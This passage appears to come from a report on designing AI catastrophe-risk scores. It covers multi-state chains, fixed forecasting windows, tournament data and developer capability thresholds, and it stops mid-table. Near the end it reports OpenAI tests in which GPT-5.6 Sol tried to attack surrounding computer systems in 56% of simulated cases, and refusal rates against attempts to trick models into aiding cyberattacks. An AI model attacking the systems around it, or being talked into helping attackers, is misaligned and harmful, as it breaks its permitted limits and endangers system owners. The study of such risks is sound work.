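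Recent evidence from AI companies fits the fast side's account of adoption. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, and that AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 5.7 workdays of effort for every human workday. Neither figure shows whether the Automated Coder has arrived, because a company can have AI write nearly all of its code and still be unwilling to lose its engineers. The figures also don't show how quickly adoption will spread beyond the companies that build the systems, which is the main concern of *AI as Normal Technology*.

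A scoring scheme can use transformation points without taking a side, as long as the risks before and after each point differ. If raters expect every risk to change slowly, the points only add labels.

### A chain of states

A scorer can replace the single date with several points by treating the future as a chain of states. Statisticians call this a multi-state model, and medical researchers use it to follow patients from health through illness to recovery or death. Each state has a yearly chance of leading to the next state and a yearly chance of catastrophe. No published TAI-relative scheme appears to use such a chain, so this is a proposal.

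The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose a first transformation has happened and a second has not. In this middle state, let c be the yearly chance of catastrophe and m the yearly chance of the second transformation. In any year one of them happens, or neither does. The chance that catastrophe comes first is

c + (1 − c − m)c + (1 − c − m)²c + … = c / (c + m)

If the annual chance of catastrophe, c, is 1% and the annual chance of the second transformation, m, is 20%, the risk that catastrophe comes first is c/(c + m) = 1/21, or about 5%. If progress slows and m falls to 5%, the risk is 1/6, or about 17%. If the second transformation never comes, there is no event to measure the risk against, so the scorer needs a time horizon. Over 70 years, the risk is 1 − 0.99^70, or about 50%.

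| Yearly chance of the second transformation | Average years in the middle state | Chance of catastrophe there |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 16.7 | 16.7% |
| None, over 70 years | 50.5 | 50.5% |

The middle state is equally dangerous per year in every row, but it lasts longer in some rows than in others. A single "Mid" score for this state would therefore hide most of the difference between the three cases.

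The same formula covers earlier states. If the years before the first transformation have a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe and a 10% yearly chance of transformation, the probability that catastrophe comes first is 0.2/10.2, or about 2.0%. With m at 20%, the chance of catastrophe at any time before the second transformation is then 2.0% plus 98.0% × 4.8%, or 6.6%.

The second transformation may also carry a transition risk, which a long wait might reduce. If this risk is 10% when m is 20%, the total risk is 4.8% + 95.2% × 10%, or 14.3%. When m is 5%, the risk from the middle state alone is 16.7%, so slower progress would be worse even if it made the transition perfectly safe. This result depends on the middle state's yearly risk being 1%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, slower progress is better if it reduces the transition risk from 10% to below about 8.7%.

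### Choosing the yearly chances

Before giving any rates, raters have to say which state the world is in now, and they may disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews in October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and 4% thought nobody could ever build it. For AI that improves itself, 26% said it was already here and 3% said it would never come. The sample is small, but it shows enough disagreement that the form should include the starting state.

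Published forecasts can then provide estimates of the yearly chances. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a transformation arrives by one date and a 90% chance by a later date, the chance that it has not arrived falls from 50% to 10% between those dates. If we assume a constant yearly rate, we can calculate it from the number of years between them. The last two columns below apply this method to Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for the Automated Coder.

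| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Yearly chance between 10% and 50% | Yearly chance between 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 51% | 49% |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 25% | 7% |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 20% | 4% |

Kokotajlo's forecast fits a constant rate. The rates in the other two forecasts fall steeply. A rate can fall even if progress doesn't slow down, because someone who is unsure whether the problem is easy or hard will conclude that it is probably hard if 2030 passes without an Automated Coder.

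Later steps are at least as uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, but treats whether that compresses years of progress into months as a separate question on which the evidence is preliminary. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. If it has not already happened, that works out at a chance of about 5% a year for the first two years and 3% a year after that.

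A scorer should handle this uncertainty by running the chain at each possible speed and averaging the resulting risks, weighted by the probability of each speed. Suppose the yearly chance of the second transformation is 20% with probability 0.6, 5% with probability 0.3, and zero with probability 0.1. The risk in the middle state is then 0.6 × 4.8% + 0.3 × 16.7% + 0.1 × 50.5%, or 12.9%. Averaging the speeds first gives a yearly chance of 13.5% and a risk of 6.9%, which is too low by almost half because it treats a one-in-ten chance of staying in the middle state for decades as slightly slower progress in every case.

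The same speed should normally apply to the whole chain, because a world that reached the first transformation quickly will often reach the second quickly too. Drawing a new speed at each step would remove that correlation.

### Seventy years in a stalled state

The 50% figure assumes that the yearly risk stays at 1% for seventy years, which is hard to believe of any technology. Even moderate trends change the answer a lot:

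| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | 23% |
| Stays the same | 50% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 95% |

A stall could make the world safer. If AI stops improving, attackers keep roughly the same tools while defenders study them, and accidents give governments a reason to act. But even if the best system gets no more capable, it can become cheaper and spread to more people, and other sciences can keep producing new dangers. The balance will differ between risks. Programmers can patch a software flaw within days of finding it, but a new pathogen stays dangerous at least until somebody develops a vaccine and people take it.

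Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the total risk, even when the true rate never changes. A rater who says 1% a year may mean that the rate is equally likely to be 1.9% or 0.1%. The risk over 70 years is then 74% at the higher rate and 7% at the lower rate, for an average of 40%. If those 70 years pass without a catastrophe, the lower rate becomes more likely, and the rater's best estimate falls from 1% to about 0.5% a year.

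A constant yearly risk is therefore acceptable for a middle state that lasts five years, but it is a poor default if the state lasts seventy. Raters could use the form to give the yearly risk at the start of a stall, after 20 years and after 50, with a sentence on what has changed. Those who enter the same number all three times would have to explain why decades of experience make no difference to the risk.

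### Domains that need their own points

A general milestone works well for misaligned AI, because that risk depends on how capable AI systems are overall. Other risks may change much earlier, or after events that have little to do with general capability. A domain needs its own transformation point if its yearly risk would change substantially even if the date of the general milestone stayed the same.

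Labour is a clear case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the United States up to 2030. In the modest one, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A scheme that dated the transformation to when machines do every task would place this mass unemployment well before it. A more useful reference point would be "AI performs 40% of today's cognitive work". The danger may also fade afterwards, because much of the modelled unemployment comes from displaced workers having to find jobs in other occupations.

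Labour also suits this kind of scoring because people seem to agree more about the consequences than about the timing. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic staff expect AI to do far more of their work than other US workers expect it to do of theirs. But in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the connection is very similar in strength. Raters from the two groups might therefore give similar risks for a labour milestone while disagreeing by many years about its date.

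For cyberattacks, the relevant abilities arrive early. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected that AI could find and patch a security flaw by about 2035 at the latest, more than a decade before it could do every task. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws. The risk may then fall if defenders fix the backlog of old flaws. In that case, the domain needs one point where the danger rises and another where it falls.

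Biological risk is harder to tie to a single transformation. A narrow program that designs viruses could raise the risk without being good at anything else, while someone with excellent designs may still lack a laboratory. Portfolio reports that roughly 70% of researchers in the 2024 round saw substantial or extreme cause for concern that dangerous groups would obtain tools such as engineered viruses in the next thirty years. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. These figures measure concern rather than timing, but they suggest that many researchers do not regard biological danger as a side effect of misaligned AI. The thresholds that AI developers set for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities are possible reference points.

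### Keeping the number of states down

The number of states grows quickly when one chain combines several transformation points. A general chain with three states, combined with a before and an after state for each of biology, cyber and labour, has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Scoring four risks in each state would take 96 yearly rates, and nobody has evidence for anything like that many. Four separate chains, one for each risk, need nine yearly rates and five chances of moving to the next state.

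Keeping the chains separate assumes that progress in one domain doesn't affect the others. If raters think one domain does affect another, they can link those two chains and keep the rest separate. For example, if general AI would change biological risk, biology needs a rate for each combination of its two states and the three general ones, which makes six rates instead of two and brings the total to 13.

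Before adding a state, a scheme's designer can check four things:

- At least one yearly risk should change by a factor that raters can defend. A change from 1% to 1.1% is smaller than the error in either number.
- Someone should be able to tell afterwards that the state has begun, even if the date is only accurate to within a few years.
- People should spend enough time in the state for it to matter. With a 50% yearly chance of moving on and a 1% yearly risk, a state contributes only about 2%, and a scorer can usually add that to the transition risk of the next step.
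- The gap between the milestones should survive a change of wording. If someone mistook the 56 years in AI Impacts' latest round for a real stage with a 1% yearly risk, the score would include a 43% chance of catastrophe during a period that may not exist.

After filling in the chain, the scorer can merge neighbouring states one pair at a time, weighting their yearly risks by the average time people spend in each. If merging a pair changes neither the order of the risks nor any decision that depends on them, the simpler chain is better. Most schemes should probably start with two or three states and add a domain-specific point only when a rater cannot answer without it.

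## Anchoring to calendar dates and fixed windows

A chain of states is useful only if someone can tell when each state begins. Scoring each risk over a fixed period, such as the years up to 2050, avoids this problem because the period doesn't depend on TAI. The score means the same thing whether TAI arrives in 2035, arrives in several steps or never arrives. Raters still have to consider when TAI will arrive, since it may change the danger, but the score doesn't show which dates they assumed.

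A stated period is a window, and it can take three forms:

- A window from today covers, say, the next five years. Both ends move forward each time somebody repeats the exercise.
- A window with a fixed end date runs from today until, say, the end of 2100, and gets shorter as time passes.
- An event window opens when something happens, as in "the ten years after powerful AI arrives".

Repeated scores can change even when nobody has revised their estimate of the danger, and the change depends on whether the scores cover a fixed number of years or end at a calendar date. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year through 2031 and a 3% chance each year after that. A score for the next five years rises from 4.9% at the start of 2027 to 6.8% a year later, because the second window includes 2032. A score for the years up to the end of 2031 falls from 4.9%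 at the start of 2027 to 2.0% at the start of 2030, because only two years remain.

### The next five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed window from September 2025 to September 2030. The MIT-led study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had 272 participants from 37 countries and covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm.

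The highest level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts answered once for business as usual, in which governments and companies take no extra measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome for four of the most severe risks:

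| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With practical measures, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and multiplying the 18 figures would not give it because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

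The Delphi panel's percentages are much higher than the 0.01–0.35% that Saeri and colleagues report from forecasting tournaments for 2030. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournaments used a far higher threshold, about 800 million deaths instead of one million, but this probably explains only part of the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all. That implies about a 16% chance by 2031 for all AI risks together. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its financial threshold was the same and its death threshold was far higher.

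Several things could account for the remaining gap. The Delphi experts could count intangible harm and may have added up losses over five years instead of looking for one event. Their results are averages, which a few high answers can raise. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, and some had nominated themselves. Two scores can therefore cover almost the same window and still measure different things.

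Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough for experts to draw on observable trends and long enough for a sudden advance in AI. This is a sensible compromise for someone planning regulation, but it excludes most of what a TAI-relative scheme is meant to cover. The 2026 expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so on that view most of the transition risk comes after September 2030. A rater who expects TAI in 2029 would place all of it inside the window. The window also misses a catastrophe in 2033 caused by a system released in 2030.

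### Fixed end dates

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters gave the risk from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction included a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
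| AI catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The extinction risk that superforecasters rank first depends on the end date. They consider nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction by 2030, but AI extinction five times as likely as nuclear extinction by 2100. A scheme that used only one of these dates would hide the reversal.

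The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For instance, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

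This suggests that the forecasters expected dangerous AI too late, which matters more for the 2030 and 2050 columns than for the 2100 one. It doesn't show whose risk estimates are better. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

In May and June 2026, the institute put the same definition of an AI catastrophe to its standing panel, but this time asked for separate answers for slow and rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

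| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about 12 in the shortest window and by five in the other two. The multiple may be smaller in the longer windows partly because AI could still become powerful after 2030 in the slow scenario, which leaves more time for the risks to converge. The 2% is therefore not a score for a century without TAI. These figures are hard to compare with the experts' 12% in 2022 because the panels differ and the new figures are conditional.

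This design handles part of the no-arrival problem because it fixes the dates and varies the assumed AI progress, so there is a score whether or not highly capable AI exists by 2030. It also lets a scorer compare AI with other dangers over the same years. The panel also gave the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of that risk each person attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

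### When the window creates the disagreement

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, worried participants gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12%. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the two groups gave medians of 40% and 30%. A scoring scheme with a horizon of 2100 would record a disagreement by a factor of about 170, while one with the longer horizon would show almost no difference between the groups.

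The questions differed in outcome as well as period, though. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning that world economic output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that kept the economy booming and left ten million people alive would not count. The thousand-year question covered extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

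If the sceptics' 0.12% came from a constant yearly rate, it would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years. For the longer period alone to raise it to 30% for the same outcome, their yearly rate after 2100 would have to be about 25 times the rate before it.

Some increase over a longer period is plausible. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that the sceptic's own view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, which fits the late date the sceptics gave for AI becoming the main force in the world. But we can't tell from the two pairs of medians how much of the change comes from the longer period and how much from the broader outcome. Separating the two would take four questions instead of two, covering both outcomes over both periods.

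Even if the longer period explained everything, the groups might still disagree on what to do. A person who expects most of the danger after 2100 can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know more about the technology, but someone who expects it before 2050 can't. The thousand-year figure helps establish whether two people disagree about the nature of AI or about its speed, but a funder with a budget for the next decade needs the shorter window.

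### Windows that open with an event

Some estimates cover a period that begins when powerful AI arrives. Suppose a rater enters 15% for "most people die within ten years of the first AI that makes human labour obsolete", and thinks there is a 60% chance that such an AI arrives before 2100. The 15% could be the risk given arrival, in which case the overall risk from arrivals before 2100 is 9%. It could also be the chance that the AI arrives before 2100 and the deaths follow, in which case the risk given arrival is 25%.

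The two readings also differ if the AI never comes. A conditional forecast has no outcome and a bet on it would be void, while a forecast that includes arrival is a forecast of something that did not happen. The form should specify which reading applies and set a date after which the AI is treated as never arriving.

After the 2022 tournament, its organisers combined an event with fixed dates by asking participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts' were 6% and 7%. The superforecasters' median tripled over the extra century, but the experts' hardly changed. This fits the pattern in the adversarial collaboration, where people who worried more about AI tended to expect the danger sooner.

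This question covers a period that ends in 2100 but has no fixed start. If AGI arrives in 2030, the period includes 70 years with AGI, but if it arrives in 2069, only 31. Two raters could therefore have given different answers because they imagined different lengths of exposure. A question about "the ten years after AGI" avoids this problem but excludes disasters that take longer to unfold.

The replies are hard to reconcile with the same people's other forecasts. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up had given an unconditional median of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. A person who gave both that figure and the 1% could consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than about 22%. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' tournament forecasts of AGI by 2050 and by 2100 gives about 42%. Differences in the definition of AGI may explain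 some of this gap, and medians from a group need not multiply the way one person's probabilities do. The follow-up question also didn't limit the cause of extinction to AI.

An event window leaves out everything that happens before it opens. It suits the transition risk from misaligned AI, but a pandemic in 2031 would not appear in the score if TAI came in 2035. To compare the two risks, the scorer has to convert the event window into a fixed-date window:

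risk before the end date = sum over arrival years of (chance of arrival that year × risk between arrival and the end date)

Suppose TAI has a 50% chance of arriving at the start of 2040, a 20% chance of arriving at the start of 2095 and a 30% chance of not arriving before 2100. Suppose also that misaligned AI poses a 10% risk, spread evenly over the ten years after arrival, and no risk at other times. Arrival in 2040 contributes 5 percentage points to the risk before 2100. Arrival in 2095 contributes 1 point, because half of its ten years fall after the end date. The total is about 6%. A reader given that total could not work out the 10% without knowing the arrival dates.

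### Choosing a window

The decision that the scores will inform should set the length. If a foundation makes grants until 2031 and the research takes ten years to have an effect, a window ending in 2031 misses most of what the money could prevent. An insurer that renews its contracts every year has little use for 2100. Once the designer knows the decision, a few rules avoid most of the trouble above:

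- Write down both dates. "The next five years" will mean something else to a person who opens the spreadsheet in 2028.
- Give every risk in the comparison the same window, and try to make the outcomes equally severe. Otherwise a long window for one risk can make it look worse than another.
- Ask for at least two end dates, one of them late enough to include most of the raters' expected arrival dates. Cumulative answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 show when each rater expects the danger without requiring anyone to define TAI.
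- For an event window, state the event, its length, the last date on which it can open, and whether the score is conditional on the event.

A much shorter window can help to check the raters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that organisers can measure who is accurate. These questions would concern progress or minor harms, since catastrophes are too rare to test forecasters on. Accuracy was only weakly linked to risk estimates in the 2022 tournament, which is a reason not to weight scores for 2100 heavily by these short-term results.

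### Converting one window into another

A scorer often has no choice of window because the estimates already exist. Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070, for example, while the tournament's longest forecasts stop at 2100. If the hazard rate is constant, a risk of p over n years becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(m/n)

over m years. A 10% risk over five years is then 19% over ten years and 79% over 75.

The tournament offers a way to test this formula, because forecasters gave answers for several dates. About 8 years lay between the final forecasts and the end of 2030, and about 78 between them and the end of 2100. Converting the medians for 2100 to the shorter period gives these results:

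| Risk | Forecast for 2100 | Converted to 2030 | Actual forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 0.43% | 0.50% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 12% | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.23% | 0.01% |

The nuclear conversion is close, as expected for a state risk from weapons that already exist. The AI conversion is about four times too high for the experts and more than twenty times too high for the superforecasters, because both groups expected most of the danger after 2030. The formula works better for smaller AI accidents. The 2026 panel's 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050 converts to 31% by the end of 2035, and the experts' own answers also imply 31%.

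Forecasters can use an uneven rate if they have a reason for one. In a set of estimates from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one member started from a 5% Metaculus forecast that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and noted that half of the catastrophes were expected by 2035. That implies a 2.5% risk by 2035, whereas a constant rate would have given about 0.7%.

The formula does not work for a transition risk. If TAI is certain to arrive in 2035 and carries a one-off risk of 10%, the score is zero for a window that ends in 2034 and 10% for every window that ends after the transition. Extending the window from 2040 to 2100 leaves the score at 10%, but the formula would increase it.

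Converting a group average to a longer window causes a different error. Suppose one rater gives a 1% risk over five years and another gives 40%, and both think the rate is constant. Over 50 years their risks are 9.6% and 99.4%, which average 54%. Averaging first gives 20.5% over five years, which converts to 90% over 50. The scorer should convert each rater's figure before averaging. Someone who has only the Delphi study's published averages cannot do that, so extending its 21.5% to 2100 would produce a meaningless number even if the yearly rates stayed the same.

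Conversion also fails if the damage adds up. Suppose a type of fraud costs $10 billion every year, and raters compare the total with the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold. The loss is $50 billion over five years, which is not catastrophic, but $110 billion over eleven years, which is. The probability of catastrophe goes from zero to 100% only because the window is longer. The tournament avoided this problem by counting deaths within any five-year period, so a later end date did not make the threshold easier to reach. But under that definition, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity evenly over thirty years would not count as a catastrophe.

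## Anchoring to capabilities, compute or measured progress

A calendar window covers the same years for every rater, but it gives no hint of what AI will be able to do in those years. Raters can instead score the risk "once AI can do X", for example the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic once an AI system can coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus. This needs neither a date nor a definition of TAI. X can be an ability, an amount of computing power, a measurement of progress or an effect on society. A good anchor passes four tests:

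- People can observe when AI reaches it.
- It tracks the risk, so the danger really is different before and after.
- Its meaning stays fixed, so a reader in 2036 will understand a score from 2026 correctly.
- It still works if TAI never comes.

As with an event window, the scorer also has to say when the period ends or ask for a yearly rate.

### How developers use capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published frameworks that tie safeguards to dangerous abilities. If a model gains one of these abilities, the matching safeguards have to be in place, even if that delays the model's release. Karnofsky (2024) calls these abilities tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment.

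OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it.

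Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. AI reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, when it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

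Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 was not the first Anthropic model to reach CB-1, so its release date doesn't mark the start of that stage.

Risks cross their thresholds at different times. OpenAI's models neared the High level for biology in June 2025, and the company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity eight months later. Cybersecurity then went from High to Critical in only seven months. A single "Mid" stage would hide these differences, and deciding whether September 2026 belongs in it would take guesswork. With capability anchors, a rater can say that cyber risk has passed Critical on OpenAI's scale and that biological risk lies between Anthropic's two levels.

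The levels don't show which risk is larger, because each company defines its own, and a cyberattack and a pandemic can do very different amounts of damage.

### Choosing a threshold

Karnofsky suggests five criteria for a tripwire:

- A plausible chain of events leads from the ability to serious harm.
- Keeping the risk low could require difficult precautions, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign state.
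- Without those precautions, there is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The criteria about harm, damage and testing matter most for risk scores. A company has reason to plan ahead when precautions are difficult, but an easily prevented risk still needs a score if nobody is preventing it. A scoring scheme that runs to 2100 can also include abilities that seem decades away.

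Karnofsky applies the criteria to six abilities: helping amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, helping states develop advanced ones, raising a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services, finding software flaws much faster, making persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two hacking abilities than for some of the others. For comparison, he cites damage estimates of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and trillions of dollars for COVID-19.

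A limit eval for the first ability might give amateurs a laboratory, an AI model and a harmless task as hard as making a weapon, then compare their results with those of a group without the model. Developers can use simpler tests to rule the ability out. If a model can't answer questions an adviser would have to answer, it probably can't advise anyone. Passing a simpler test is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and even passing the limit eval wouldn't establish that the model makes attacks more likely outside the laboratory. Karnofsky thinks that once a model passes the limit eval, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it does.

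### What developers can observe

It can take a lot of work to establish that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI's testing of Astra shows. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

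It is harder to show that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* complains that the autonomy tests have become too easy to separate one model from another, so Anthropic is "going on vibes". The CB-2 decision also depends on labour-intensive evaluations, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The reviewers knew of no new automated test that Anthropic had introduced for this threshold since May.

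Many specialists share these doubts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They also agreed that the weaknesses of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21), though respondents from the private sector agreed less (0.67) than the others (1.46). The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are.

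A scorer can allow for this uncertainty by recording both when the developer could no longer rule the ability out and when it concluded that the model had it. For Astra, these dates were less than four weeks apart. The gap could be much longer for an ability that takes long laboratory studies to assess, so the scheme should specify which date starts the new stage.

### When the wording changes

Companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold in April 2026 and rewrote CB-2 in May. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that the new CB-2 is strictly harder to reach. The old wording covered significant help to people trying to make new weapons, while the new wording covers only AI that can stand in for top specialists. On that reading, a model could give a weapons team a great deal of other help and still fall short of the threshold.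 Anthropic says the change made the threshold match the danger better. Both claims could be true, but a score for "before CB-2" from early 2026 may then describe a less dangerous period than one from September.

If a scoring scheme copies the full wording and version number of a company's capability definition, the scorer can keep using that definition after the company changes it. The company may stop testing for the old definition, though, and someone else would then have to judge when a model meets it.

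The baseline also needs to stay constant. Anthropic's policy compares a team that has the model being assessed with one that has only the best AI of 2023. If the comparison were with the previous year's AI, each model might add only a little and never cross the threshold, even if the models together had made weapons far easier to develop.

### Ability is only part of the risk

A capability threshold describes a model, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and how well others can defend themselves. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each successful request did twice as much damage because Astra is more capable, the expected damage would still fall by more than half (2 × 8.5/41 ≈ 0.4). This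 calculation is too optimistic about misuse, since attackers can try again or steal the model, but it shows that a model can be more capable of causing harm without increasing the expected damage.

A model's own behaviour also matters. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in simulated tests where they could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These are the company's own results under artificial conditions, so they don't establish that Astra will behave well elsewhere. But they are a reason to score attacks by a model separately from attacks that people carry out with its help.

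*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) lists other weaknesses of capability tests. A test gives only a lower bound on capability, because a better user may get more out of the model. It can also miss a model that is poor at most things but very good at the one step attackers struggle with. Caputo and colleagues prefer to sort AI systems by expected harm, based on the estimated likelihood and severity of damage. That makes sense for a regulator, but it would be circular as an anchor, because the risk score is supposed to supply that estimate.

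Defences also change over time. Karnofsky notes that restrictions on ordering synthetic DNA could make the same AI model less dangerous, so anyone who scores the risk after CB-1 should say whether the score assumes today's defences or those expected at the time. The scheme should also give separate dates for the first model with safeguards to reach a threshold and the first that anyone can download and modify. The second date may matter more for misuse.

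A capability anchor can still be used if TAI never comes, as long as AI reaches the capability. AI has already reached CB-1, so the years after it are a real period to score, whatever happens next. AI may never reach CB-2, so a rater scoring the years after it must estimate the chance of that, as with TAI. That chance should be smaller than for TAI because the threshold is lower.

### Why a compute mark drifts

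Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is attractive as an anchor because developers can count it and often know it in advance. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. The Longterm Wiki's draft suggests 10^28 as a possible annotation.

The capability that a given amount of compute buys goes up as methods improve. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will need C/g^t operations after t years. For a capability that takes 10^28 operations today, four years make this difference:

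| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after four years |
|---|---|
| None | 10^28 |
| Threefold | about 1.2 × 10^26 |
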